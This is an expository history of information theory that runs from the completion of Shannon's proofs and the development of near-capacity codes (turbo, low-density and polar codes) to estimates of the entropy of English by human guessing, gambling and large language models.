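Textbooks often call the level-counting formula Hartley's rule and date it to 1928. They write it as log₂(1 + A/Δ) bits per pulse, for signals between −A and A volts and noise that never exceeds Δ volts. Rioul and Magossi found neither A nor Δ in Hartley's paper, which left noise out. They traced the attribution to a 1965 textbook by John Wozencraft and Irwin Jacobs, and probably through it to Cherry's 1951 history. Cherry said that Hartley had implied such a rule, but took the formula itself from Tuller.

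They also showed that the rule can agree exactly with Shannon's formula. In the earlier example, with voltages from −0.7 to 0.7 and interference below 0.1 volt, eight values fit, so the rule gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits per pulse. If the sender uses the eight values equally often, the average squared signal voltage, P, is 0.21. If the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 volt, its average square, N, is about 0.0033. The ratio P/N is then 63, and Shannon's formula also gives ½ log₂(1 + 63) = 3 bits.

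This works for any whole number of levels, and 3 bits is the true capacity of this channel when the signal must stay within 0.7 volts. Rioul and Magossi explain the match by noting that in both this channel and the Gaussian channel, when the input achieves capacity, the received signal has the same distribution as the noise, only stretched. They then construct a series of channels between the two by adding together more and more independent uniform noises, whose sum approaches the bell curve. Shannon's formula holds for all of them, although each needs a different restriction on the signal.

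The two channels have the same capacity per pulse but need different equipment. With noise that never exceeds 0.1 volt, the receiver reads each of the eight values correctly and needs no code. With Gaussian noise of the same power, it misreads about one pulse in 14, so getting close to 3 bits per pulse takes a long code.

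## Mathematicians repair the proofs and engineers find the codes, 1949 to 2009

Mathematicians took about ten years to complete the proofs in Shannon's 1948 paper, and engineers took more than four decades to find practical codes close to the Shannon limit.

The first prominent complaint about the proofs came from Joseph Doob, one of America's leading probability theorists, who reviewed the paper for *Mathematical Reviews* in 1949. The American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints the review. Most of it summarises the results, but near the end Doob called the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical. He added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". (His own summary has a slip, at least in the reprint. The formula for a noisy telephone line divides by the signal power instead of the noise power, so a stronger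 signal would carry less.)

Shannon disliked Doob's review, and nearly forty years later he told an interviewer that Doob hadn't read the paper carefully, according to *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon. But Shannon had admitted in the paper to taking "occasional liberties" with mathematical limits, which he thought he could justify in every case of practical interest. Some engineers complained instead that the paper, which has 23 theorems, was too mathematical.

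Shannon's proofs had several gaps, though Doob didn't list them. Shannon had proved that long messages are typical, but only for sources with a finite number of states. His random codebooks bounded the average error over all messages, so particular messages might have much higher error rates. He claimed that no code can exceed capacity even if its users tolerate errors in half of their signals, but he proved only that some equivocation must remain. For continuous signals, he replaced sums with integrals without fully checking the limits.

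### Sources with a long memory

Brockway McMillan, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, extended the result on typical messages in *The Basic Theorems of Information Theory* (McMillan, 1953). He explained and partly criticised Shannon's model, then proved that for any stationary, ergodic source with a finite alphabet, the quantity (1/N) log₂(1/p) approaches the entropy H as the message length N grows. Here p is the probability of the message that occurs.

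A source is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time. A stationary source is *ergodic* if there is no way to divide its endless messages into two classes, each with nonzero probability, so that removing any number of symbols from the start of a message never changes its class.

Shannon's non-ergodic source, which picks one of two processes at the start and keeps to it, shows why McMillan needed this condition. If the source is equally likely to pick a fair coin or the 11 per cent coin, its entropy is 0.75 bits per flip. But a long record of N flips has probability about 2^(−N) if it comes from the fair coin and about 2^(−N/2) if it comes from the other. A designer who allowed 0.75 digits per flip would have too few for half of the records and more than enough for the rest.

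The logarithm of a message's probability is a sum with one term for each symbol, and each term depends on the earlier symbols. In Shannon's case, the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so he could count how often each state led to each symbol. In a novel, a name on the first page may affect the words on page 300, and no small set of states can capture this dependence. McMillan showed that the average of the terms still converges to H.

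### An error limit for every message

*Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) recounts that Edgar Gilbert, also at Bell, thought in 1952 that the coding theorems didn't apply to the telephone industry. A small average error isn't much use if the exchange nearly always misreads a few particular telephone numbers.

Amiel Feinstein answered this objection in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, Feinstein (1954) chose the codewords one at a time and made sure that each met the error limit before adding it. Suppose, for example, that the line with 11 per cent errors carries blocks of 1,000 digits and that no message may fail more than once in 100 blocks.

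1. Pick any string as the first codeword, and assign to it all the blocks that differ from it in at most 140 places. Noise carries the codeword outside this region only about once in 700 blocks.
2. Look for another string that still lands inside its own region at least 99 times in 100 after the designer removes every block already assigned. Make it a codeword and assign the remaining part of its region to it.
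3. Repeat until no string qualifies.

The process can't stop early. Once it stops, sending any unused string must produce one of the assigned blocks at least 1/100 − 1/700 of the time, or 0.86 per cent, since otherwise that string would have become a codeword. Sending a codeword produces one even more often. If the sender picked strings at random, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ received blocks would be equally likely, so the assigned blocks must make up at least 0.86 per cent of them. Each codeword was assigned at most about 2⁵⁸⁰ blocks, so there must be at least 0.0086 × 2⁴²⁰, or about 2⁴¹³, codewords, which is more than enough to send 400 bits in every block.

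Shannon's random codes can give the same kind of guarantee. If a codebook fails once in 700 blocks on average, at most half of its codewords can fail more than once in 350. Discarding the worse half leaves only codewords that fail at most once in 350 blocks, and each block then carries one bit less. Gilbert's objection was fair to the theorem as Shannon stated it, but the method behind the theorem could meet it.

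Feinstein also showed that the equivocation of a whole block goes to zero as blocks get longer, whereas Shannon had shown this only for the equivocation per symbol. An equivocation of a thousandth of a bit per symbol would still leave the receiver with 1,000 bits of uncertainty about a block of a million symbols.

### What happens above capacity

Suppose the sender transmits 600 bits per block of 1,000 digits on the same line, whose capacity is 500 bits per block. Shannon's argument shows that at least 100 bits of equivocation remain in each block. Fano taught an inequality in his lectures that limits the equivocation to about 1 + 600q bits when a share q of the blocks come out wrong. Since at least 100 bits remain, q must be at least 16.5 per cent.

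The true share is far higher. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible received blocks are divided among 2⁶⁰⁰ codewords, an average of 2⁴⁰⁰ each, so the receiver can correct about 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns of errors per codeword. Each pattern is a record of 1,000 flips of the 11 per cent coin, and the 2⁴⁰⁰ most probable records have a combined probability of only about 0.1 per cent. At least 99.9 per cent of the blocks must therefore be decoded wrongly, and the share is even higher for longer blocks.

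The *strong converse* is the general form of this result: at any rate above capacity, the probability of error approaches 1 as blocks get longer. In 1957 Wolfowitz, in *The Coding of Messages Subject to Chance Errors*, gave what he believed was its first proof, for channels with two symbols and no memory. If every message has an error probability below some fixed level λ, which can be anything less than 1, a code with blocks of n digits has at most

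2^(nC + K√n)

codewords, where K is a constant that depends on λ and the channel. The term with the square root becomes negligible next to nC as n grows, so tolerating more errors barely raises the rate.

Wolfowitz sorted the codewords into groups so that those in each group had nearly the same share of 1s. Each codeword needs its own set of at least 2^(nH(Y|X)) received blocks, apart from a factor like the one above, and the codewords in a group have only about 2^(nH(Y)) blocks to divide among them. A group can therefore hold at most about 2^(nC) codewords. The number of groups grows only like √n, so the whole code can also have at most about 2^(nC) codewords.

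Wolfowitz also questioned "whether random codes are properly codes at all". That doubt seems too severe, because Shannon used the random choice only to prove that at least one fixed codebook is good. Wolfowitz's own definition of a code was a useful addition because it sets an error limit for every message, regardless of how often the sender uses each one.

The strong converse doesn't hold for every channel. It fails, for example, on a line that is permanently either dead or subject to 11 per cent errors, with equal probability. Errors can't become rare at any positive rate, so the capacity is zero. The strong converse would then require the error probability at 0.4 bits per digit to approach 1, but a good code fails only about half the time, however long its blocks are. Chen and Alajaji (1995) showed in *Strong Converse, Feedback Channel Capacity and Hypothesis Testing* that the strong converse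 holds if and only if the information that a received block carries about the sent block, divided by the block length, settles at a constant. On this line, it settles at one value if the line is dead and at another if it works.

### Moscow, and Shannon's second proof

The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin gave the theory its first full mathematical treatment in papers of 1953 and 1956, which appeared in English as a book in 1957. He dealt with channels with finite memory, where the noise on one digit can depend on nearby digits, as it does when pulses overlap on a cable. For such channels, the typical-message argument has to work for the received signal as well as the source. Khinchin proved that an ergodic source produces an ergodic received signal. Wolfowitz credited him with carrying out McMillan's programme "correctly and without gaps".

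Khinchin also pointed out that nobody had proved, or even outlined a proof, that codes can't exceed capacity on channels with memory. In 1954, Feinstein had likewise described this as unproven. Wolfowitz announced an upper bound for such channels in a note added to his 1957 paper.

Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet probabilist, took up continuous signals. Writing down an exact voltage would take infinitely many digits, so its entropy in the ordinary sense is infinite. Shannon's integral for continuous signals gives a finite number, but that number depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from volts to millivolts adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In 1956, according to *Kolmogorov's Legacy* (Levashkin, Alexandrov and Guzmán-Arenas, 2020), Kolmogorov told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the basic concept for general signals should be the information in one object about another.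 This quantity, called mutual information, stays the same when the units change. In 1959 his student Roland Dobrushin published a coding theorem for a very wide class of sources and channels.

Feinstein had treated continuous signals more concretely. He imagined a bad telegrapher who intends to send only dots, dashes and pauses but produces an endless variety of waveforms. Because there are only finitely many intended signals, the variation in the waveforms can be treated as noise. He defined the capacity of a continuous channel as the highest value that can be approached using finite sets of signals, and proved that under suitable conditions this agrees with Shannon's definition.

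Shannon returned to the proof himself in 1957. For a channel without memory, he showed that some code with block length n and rate R has an average error of at most

Prob(information per symbol ≤ R + θ) + 2^(−nθ)

for any positive θ. The first term is the chance that the noise is unusually heavy, and the second covers wrong codewords that happen to match. If R + θ is below capacity, both shrink exponentially as n grows. This replaced the "about" and "small" of 1948 with a bound that an engineer can calculate.

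### What changed, and what engineers did meanwhile

None of this work forced Shannon to withdraw a main result. The information theorist Sergio Verdú, quoted in *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, judged that essentially everything Shannon claimed was true and that the paper's weak point was its converses. Kolmogorov called Shannon's intuition "amazingly accurate", but noted that Shannon left rigorous proofs of the difficult cases to others. Doob was therefore right to complain about the proofs, but wrong to be suspicious of Shannon. In 1963 Doob introduced him at the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture.

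Engineers were using the theory before mathematicians repaired its proofs. Jerome Wiesner, who directed the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1953 that before the theory they had been like petroleum engineers without the gallon. In 1952 David Huffman, a student in Fano's class, found a way to construct the best possible code for any list of messages with known probabilities. His method repeatedly joins the two least probable entries into one, and each join adds a digit to the codeword of every message in the joined entry. The code for pairs of flips of the 11 per cent coin is an example. By the mid-1950s, Bell engineers had designed a facsimile code that sent drawings at about 12 per cent of the usual rate.

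Noisy channels gave engineers more trouble, though not because of gaps in the proofs. Varshney quotes engineers who found that codes near Shannon's limit needed too much equipment. For messages of about ten decimal digits, two Bell engineers found little difference between one code and another.

Doob (1959), in *Editorial*, found it extraordinary that putting the subject on a mathematical basis seemed to have had "no effect whatever on its applications". This fairly describes the first ten years, though it is slightly too strong, since a telephone engineer had demanded the limit on every message's error. Engineers could use entropy and capacity as targets once they believed the theorems, and most believed Shannon's outline.

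### Codes with structure

Fano later credited the theorem with starting the search for codes. In an interview for *Information Theory and the Digital Age*, by Aftab, Cheung and colleagues, he recalled that Shannon had shown "that it could be done, so people tried to do it".

Hamming's code, which Shannon had used as an example in 1948, shows what structure can do. Each block has seven digits, and three checks each require an even number of 1s among four of them. The checks cover these positions:

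| Check | Positions covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If noise reverses digit 6, checks 2 and 4 fail. The receiver adds the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4 = 6, to find the error without searching a codebook. On a line with 1 per cent errors, only about one block in 500 has more than one error and comes out wrong. But the code sends only 4/7 of a bit per digit, well below the capacity of 0.92. Longer codes of the same family use a smaller share of their digits for checks, but they still correct only one error per block, and a block of 1,023 digits would typically contain ten.

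Peter Elias, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved in the mid-1950s that codes made entirely of such checks can approach the capacity of a line that reverses digits at random. This removed one of the two obstacles to Shannon's method. The sender no longer needed a codebook with 2⁴⁰⁰ entries to send 400 bits in 1,000 digits, because a table of 400 rows and 1,000 columns defines the whole code. The receiver still had no quick way to find the most likely codeword when hundreds of checks overlapped.

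According to *Channel Coding*, a history by Daniel Costello and David Forney, most researchers designed codes with algebra for about two decades. A smaller group stayed closer to Shannon's random codes. Forney showed in his 1965 thesis that combining a short code with a long one can reach any rate below capacity, with decoding work that grows only as a power of the block length. Near capacity, though, the short code becomes too long to decode in practice.

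Robert Gallager, another student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed a different solution in his 1960 thesis. In his *low-density parity-check codes*, each check covers only a few digits, chosen more or less at random. In one version, each check covers six digits and each digit belongs to three checks, so half the digits carry the message.

The receiver first estimates the probability that each digit is 1 from what arrived. For every check, it then predicts each digit from the other five. If 5 per cent of the digits are wrong, this prediction is right about 80 per cent of the time. The receiver combines this weak evidence with evidence from the digit's other checks, updates all the probabilities and repeats. Each round needs only a few steps per digit. Later analysis showed that with very long blocks this method corrects error rates of up to about 8.4 per cent. The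 limit for any code that uses half of its digits for the message is 11 per cent.

Computers in the early 1960s were too slow to make much use of this, and most researchers forgot the codes for some thirty years.

### Reaching the limit

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima, working in France, presented *turbo codes* at a conference in Geneva. The transmitter uses simple encoders to compute two sets of check digits, one from the message in its original order and one from the same message shuffled. The receiver decodes one set to get a probability for every message digit, uses these probabilities as a starting point for decoding the other set, and continues alternating between the two.

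Their simulation used blocks of 65,536 digits and 18 rounds of decoding. One digit in 100,000 was decoded wrongly when the signal power was 0.7 decibels, or about 17 per cent, above Shannon's limit, the theoretical minimum for that rate. Without a code, the same error rate would have required about nine times the minimum power.

The inventors had no proof that their codes would work so well, and other engineers were sceptical until they reproduced the results. The success of turbo codes also revived interest in Gallager's codes, which David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered in the mid-1990s. By 2001 Sae-Young Chung, Forney and two colleagues had simulated a low-density code within 0.04 decibels of the limit, a difference of 1 per cent in power. It used blocks of ten million digits, which would cause a long delay on a telephone call. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding*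 (2015) points out that a code that can be implemented isn't necessarily practical.

Erdal Arıkan, at Bilkent University in Ankara, published a construction with a proof in 2009. His *polar codes* are easiest to explain on a line that loses half of its digits but shows the receiver which ones are missing, so that its capacity is half a bit per digit. To send two message digits, a and b, the sender transmits one digit that is 0 if a and b are equal and 1 if they differ, followed by b itself. The receiver works out a first, which requires both transmitted digits and so fails three times in four. Once the receiver knows a, either transmitted digit is enough to find b, so this step fails only one time in four. The pair still carries one bit on average, but b is now more likely to be recovered than a digit sent alone, and a is less likely.

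Applying the same step to pairs of pairs, and so on, drives the message digits further apart:

| Digits combined | Chance that each message digit is lost (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 75, 25 |
| 4 | 94, 56, 44, 6 |
| 8 | 99.6, 88, 81, 68, 32, 19, 12, 0.4 |

As blocks get longer, almost every position becomes either nearly perfect or nearly useless. Arıkan proved that the share of nearly perfect positions approaches the capacity, and that the same happens on lines that reverse digits. The sender puts the message in the good positions and fills the rest with zeros that the receiver already knows. Encoding and decoding a block of n digits takes roughly n log₂ n steps, or about 20 million for a million digits.

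At the block lengths that most equipment uses, polar codes with Arıkan's original decoder left more errors than the best turbo and low-density codes. Those codes had no comparable proof for ordinary noisy lines. Engineers later improved the polar decoder, and the 5G mobile standard uses polar codes for short control messages and Gallager's low-density codes for data.

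## Measuring the entropy of English, from Shannon's guessing game to language models

The source coding theorem makes entropy the limit on compression, so to know how far English can be compressed, we need to know its entropy. We can calculate the entropy of the coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time directly from the formula. Nobody has a complete table of probabilities for English, so researchers have had to estimate its entropy, and they still disagree about the value.

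In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted letters to show that the law of large numbers also holds for events that depend on each other. He sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants. Vowels made up 43 per cent of the total, but only 13 per cent of the letters that followed a vowel and 66 per cent of those that followed a consonant. In Shannon's terms, the choice between vowel and consonant has an entropy of 0.99 bits for someone who knows only the overall frequencies, and 0.76 bits for someone who also knows the type of the previous letter. In 1948 Shannon modelled English as a "Markoff process", but for the mathematics he cited a French treatise, not Markov's letter counts.

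### From random letters to pairs of words

To show how such a process approaches English, Shannon produced six samples of text, each using more of the language's statistics than the one before. He used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. He calculated the entropies in the last column in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951).

| Rule | Start of the sample | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
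| All symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ | 4.76 |
| Symbols as common as in English | OCRO HLI RGWR | 4.03 |
| Each symbol depends on the one before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE | 3.32 |
| Each symbol depends on the two before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT | 3.1 |
| Words as common as in English | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD | 2.14 |
| Each word depends on the one before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK | not given |

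Shannon used a book of random numbers for the first two samples. For the third, he opened an ordinary book at random and wrote down a letter from the page. He then turned to another page, read until he came to the same letter, and wrote down the letter after it. He looked for that new letter on a third page, and so on. This method gives the right frequencies without a table, because H will follow a T found at random about as often as it follows T in English. He made the later samples in a similar way, but stopped at pairs of words because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

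Models of this kind are now called *n-gram* models, where n is the number of neighbouring symbols or words they take into account. Shannon noticed that the samples read well over about twice that range. In the last sample, one run of ten words could pass for part of an English sentence, although he chose each word by looking only at the one before.

The figure of 2.14 bits is too high because of a mistake. Shannon assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n and ended the list at word 8,727, where he thought the probabilities added up to 1. This gave him 11.82 bits per word. The probabilities actually add up to 1 at about word 12,400, which gives an entropy of 9.7 bits per word, or about 1.8 bits per symbol.

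In 1948 Shannon kept his wartime estimate that English is about half redundant, and described ways to check it. One was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If they can do so with half the letters missing, the redundancy must be more than half. He also showed how redundancy limits crossword puzzles. Any grid of letters would be a crossword in a language with no redundancy, but hardly any large grid would work in a very redundant one. On his rough assumptions, 50 per cent redundancy is just low enough for large crosswords, and 33 per cent would be low enough for three-dimensional ones.

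### The guessing game

Shannon couldn't extend his tables of letter frequencies much further, because each extra letter multiplies the number of combinations by 27. In 1951 he used a person instead, because anyone who speaks English knows a lot about which letters are likely to come next, even if they could never write it all down.

The guesser sees the text so far and guesses the next symbol until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. One of Shannon's passages begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". Of its 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 on the first try and 8 on the second, and needed more than five tries for only 8.

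The numbers are enough to reconstruct the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given the numbers 1, 1, 1, 5, the twin writes down their first guess for each of the first three letters, T, H and E, and their fifth guess for the fourth, R. The list of numbers is therefore a code for the text, and it is easy to compress because most of the numbers are 1.

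Suppose we encode each number according to how often it occurs in the passage. A 1 costs log₂(102/79) = 0.37 bits, a 2 costs log₂(102/8) = 3.67 bits, and a 5, which occurs twice, costs 5.67 bits. The first twelve symbols then cost:

| Symbols | Guesses needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| T, H, E | 1, 1, 1 | 1.11 |
| R | 5 | 5.67 |
| E, space | 1, 1 | 0.74 |
| I | 2 | 3.67 |
| S, space | 1, 1 | 0.74 |
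| N | 2 | 3.67 |
| O, space | 1, 1 | 0.74 |

The total is 16.3 bits, or 1.4 bits per symbol, which is also the average for the whole passage. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the total would be 57 bits.

A code like this gives an upper bound on the entropy, since a better one might exist. The frequencies of the guess numbers also give a lower bound. Imagine a guesser who is right the first time for 80 per cent of letters and the second time for the other 20 per cent. Perhaps every letter was an 80–20 choice between two candidates, in which case the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. But perhaps 60 per cent of the letters were certain, and the other 40 per cent were even choices between two. The guesser would get half of those 40 per cent on the first try, so the record would look the same, but the entropy would be only 0.40 bits. Shannon proved that these are the extremes. If qᵢ is the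 share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on try i,

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages of fifteen letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. He didn't name the guesser, but he thanked his wife Mary and Barney Oliver for help with the experiments. The guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. In a separate test, the guesser had about 100 letters of context. Shannon calculated the first two sets of results from frequency tables.

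| Letters already known | Right on first guess (per cent) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 67 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 58 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
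| 12 | 66 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 72 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| About 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Extra context can't raise the true values, so any rises in the bounds show how much error remains with 100 samples. The lower bound also assumes that the guesser always tries the likeliest letter first, which no person does. Shannon made some rough calculations and concluded that the bound was loose enough to hold anyway.

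Shannon settled on an entropy of about one bit per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75 per cent. He expected that counting patterns across paragraphs and chapters would raise the redundancy further, but warned that the figures would then depend more on the type of text.

In another test, the guesser worked backwards from the end of a passage. In theory, English has the same entropy in both directions. The guesser found guessing backwards much harder, but was right on the first try 66 times out of 101, compared with 70 going forwards.

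### Bets instead of guesses

A guess number doesn't record how confident the guesser was. A letter that seemed certain and one that seemed only slightly more likely than the next both count as a first guess. As Mahoney explains, many different sets of probabilities therefore produce the same ranking, so the method can give only a range for the entropy.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. The gambler divides all their money among the 27 symbols and gets back 27 times whatever they put on the right one. Spreading the money evenly leaves it unchanged. Someone who always puts half of it on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 each time. If a gambler starts with one dollar and has S dollars after n symbols, the estimate is

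log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

For a gambler who always bets half their money on the right symbol, the estimate is log₂ 27 − log₂ 13.5 = 1 bit. The share of the money bet on a symbol serves as its probability, so the gambler has to reveal how confident they are. Debowski (2018) states the theorem behind the method, that no gambler's estimate can settle below the entropy on a long enough text.

Cover and King reused Malone's book. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that individual gamblers' estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and that pooling the bets gave 1.25. It also repeats Cover and King's warning that English comes from many sources, each with its own entropy.

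### A computer takes over the guessing

People tire after guessing or betting on a few hundred letters. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) replaced human guessers with a computer model that predicts each word from the two before it. The team, at IBM, estimated the model's probabilities from 583 million words of news, novels, encyclopedias, parliamentary debates and office letters. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, which contains nearly six million characters from 500 documents published in 1961.

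They measured the model by its *cross-entropy*. If a source produces x with probability p(x) and the model gives it probability m(x), this is

H(P, M) = −Σ p(x) log₂ m(x)

Suppose someone believes that the 11 per cent coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A code designed for this belief uses log₂(1/0.20) = 2.32 digits for heads and 0.32 for tails. The average is 0.11 × 2.32 + 0.89 × 0.32 = 0.54 digits per flip, compared with an entropy of 0.50. A code designed for a fair coin uses one digit per flip. No code can average less than the entropy, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy, and the excess measures how wrong the model is.

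Brown and colleagues' model had a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character. This is higher than the estimates from human guessers, partly because people predict better than this model does, but it is based on a far larger sample. The model also predicted all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, so its figure isn't directly comparable with an estimate for 27 symbols.

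They stressed that the model must be built without knowledge of the test text. Otherwise, a model could give the test text a probability of 1, and its cross-entropy would be zero. Even limiting the model to words that occur in the test text would lower the cross-entropy, so it would no longer be a bound on the entropy of English.

### The training loss is a code length

A modern language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. In English, a token averages between four and five characters.

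Training adjusts the numbers to lower the *loss*, which for most language models is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the model's cross-entropy on the training text. Suppose the next four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. They cost 1, 3, 2 and 2 bits, so the total is 8 bits and the loss is 2 bits per token. (Programmers usually use natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

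*Arithmetic coding* turns these probabilities into a file. It extends the running totals in Shannon's second proof to a whole text. Each possible text gets its own stretch of the line between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the text's probability. The four tokens together have a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256, so their stretch is 1/256 long, and about eight binary digits are enough to identify it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of the file as approximately the sum of log₂(1/p) over all the tokens. In the version Brown and colleagues describe, rounding adds less than two binary digits to the file for the whole text.

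The training loss multiplied by the number of tokens is therefore the length of the compressed text. Training a language model to lower this loss shortens the code, and Shannon's theorem sets the limit on how short it can get for new text from the same source. The limit doesn't apply to the training text, because a model can memorise it. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) found that models generalised better if training brought their loss close to the estimated entropy of the text but not below it.

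The receiver needs the same model as the sender, just as Shannon's guesser needed an identical twin. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) points out that in Shannon's formulation the size of the model doesn't count, provided that both ends agree on it beforehand. But size matters to someone who only wants to send one novel, because a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, many thousands of times more than the novel.

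### Measurements with large language models

In *LLMZip* (2023), Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues combined Meta's LLaMA-7B with an arithmetic coder and tested it on text from Wikipedia. The model had probably seen Wikipedia in training, so they also tested it on a book that Project Gutenberg had released only days earlier. But Gutenberg mostly publishes old books, and a copy may have been online before.

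Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on web pages and other text collections, with up to about 10,000 characters of context. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used Llama-3.3-70B on Reddit stories and got 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) avoids the problem of training data by using no language model. Its estimator counts which symbols follow which strings in the text, and leaves out strings that occur too rarely.

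| Estimate | Text | Symbols | Bits per character | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Wikipedia | 27 | 0.71 | Likely |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | One Gutenberg book | 27 | 0.85 | Possible |
| Scheibner and colleagues | Web pages | 93 | Between 0.6 and 1.3 with 100 characters of context, lower with more | Likely for at least one model |
| Zhong and colleagues | 925 Reddit stories | Tokens | About 0.9 to 1.2 | Possible |
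| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Gutenberg prose | 27 | 0.77 | None, as it uses no trained model |

These figures are broadly consistent with Shannon's range, even though he had only one book and a few thousand guesses. They don't establish a single value, because the texts and symbols differ and any overlap with the training data makes a figure too low to serve as an upper bound. Even without overlap, a model's code length is only an upper bound on the entropy. Badger and Neligeorge consider accurate estimates from ordinary language models computationally infeasible at present.

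English may not have a single entropy value. Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy levels off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a curve that keeps falling in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of letters of context. On that curve, a text with 1 bit per letter after 100 letters would have 0.1 bits per letter after 10,000, and the entropy of English would approach zero as the context grew. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a later version of Hilberg's hypothesis in which the entropy falls towards a positive value instead.

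Scheibner and colleagues found that the code length for web pages was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Hilberg's curve. For poetry it seemed to level off. They couldn't tell whether such differences came from the texts or from the models' training data. They also found evidence of long-range structure that doesn't depend on any model, by counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart in the web pages. The mutual information between the two characters was tiny but measurable at distances of thousands of characters, and it fell by only about a quarter each time the distance grew tenfold. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) likewise reports structure in long documents over many orders of magnitude.

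One explanation is that a reader who has seen more of a document knows better what kind of document it is. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow fall mainly to remaining uncertainty about which grammar governs a text. Scheibner and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which each document has hidden properties that affect all of its words. They calculate that, in this case, less than half a bit of entropy per character would remain once the reader knew those properties.

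### Prediction and meaning

In his 1951 paper, Shannon studied how well someone can predict the next letter of a text. The guesser surely used the text's meaning, and Shannon observed that most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the "line of thought" could branch. But his formulas use only the number of guesses, so they would give the same result for someone who needed as many guesses but had only memorised letter patterns and understood nothing of the text.

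Brown and colleagues called the central idea of their model "almost moronic" as linguistics, because it ignored meaning and most of grammar. They expected research on meaning and grammar to improve prediction. Later researchers reached much lower code lengths mostly by training larger networks on more text, without building in a theory of meaning.

A low loss doesn't by itself show that a model understands what it reads. Suppose someone replaced each English word with its own invented word in every text. The entropy per word would stay exactly the same, and a model that predicts whole words could reach the same loss, although the invented words would mean nothing to an English reader. One could reply that the replacement preserves all the relationships between the words, and that understanding consists in following those relationships. That may be right, but it isn't part of Shannon's theory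 and can't be tested with it.

Zhong and colleagues tried to connect entropy to meaning more directly. They had a language model divide each story into at most four coherent parts, then divide each part again, down to single words. They then calculated the entropy of a random process that divides a text the same way and got about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they had measured for the stories. Children's stories fitted a process with fewer parts at each step and had lower entropy, while poetry needed more parts and had higher entropy.

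The match is suggestive, but it is unclear why the two numbers should agree, because the random process determines only where the divisions fall, not which words fill the parts. Random cuts also produced parts of nearly the same sizes as the language model's cuts, but the language model's followed the clauses of the text much more closely. The entropy of the random process doesn't take this difference into account.

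Low loss doesn't require factual accuracy either. If most writers give the wrong date for a battle, a model that predicts the wrong date will compress their texts better than one that predicts the right date.

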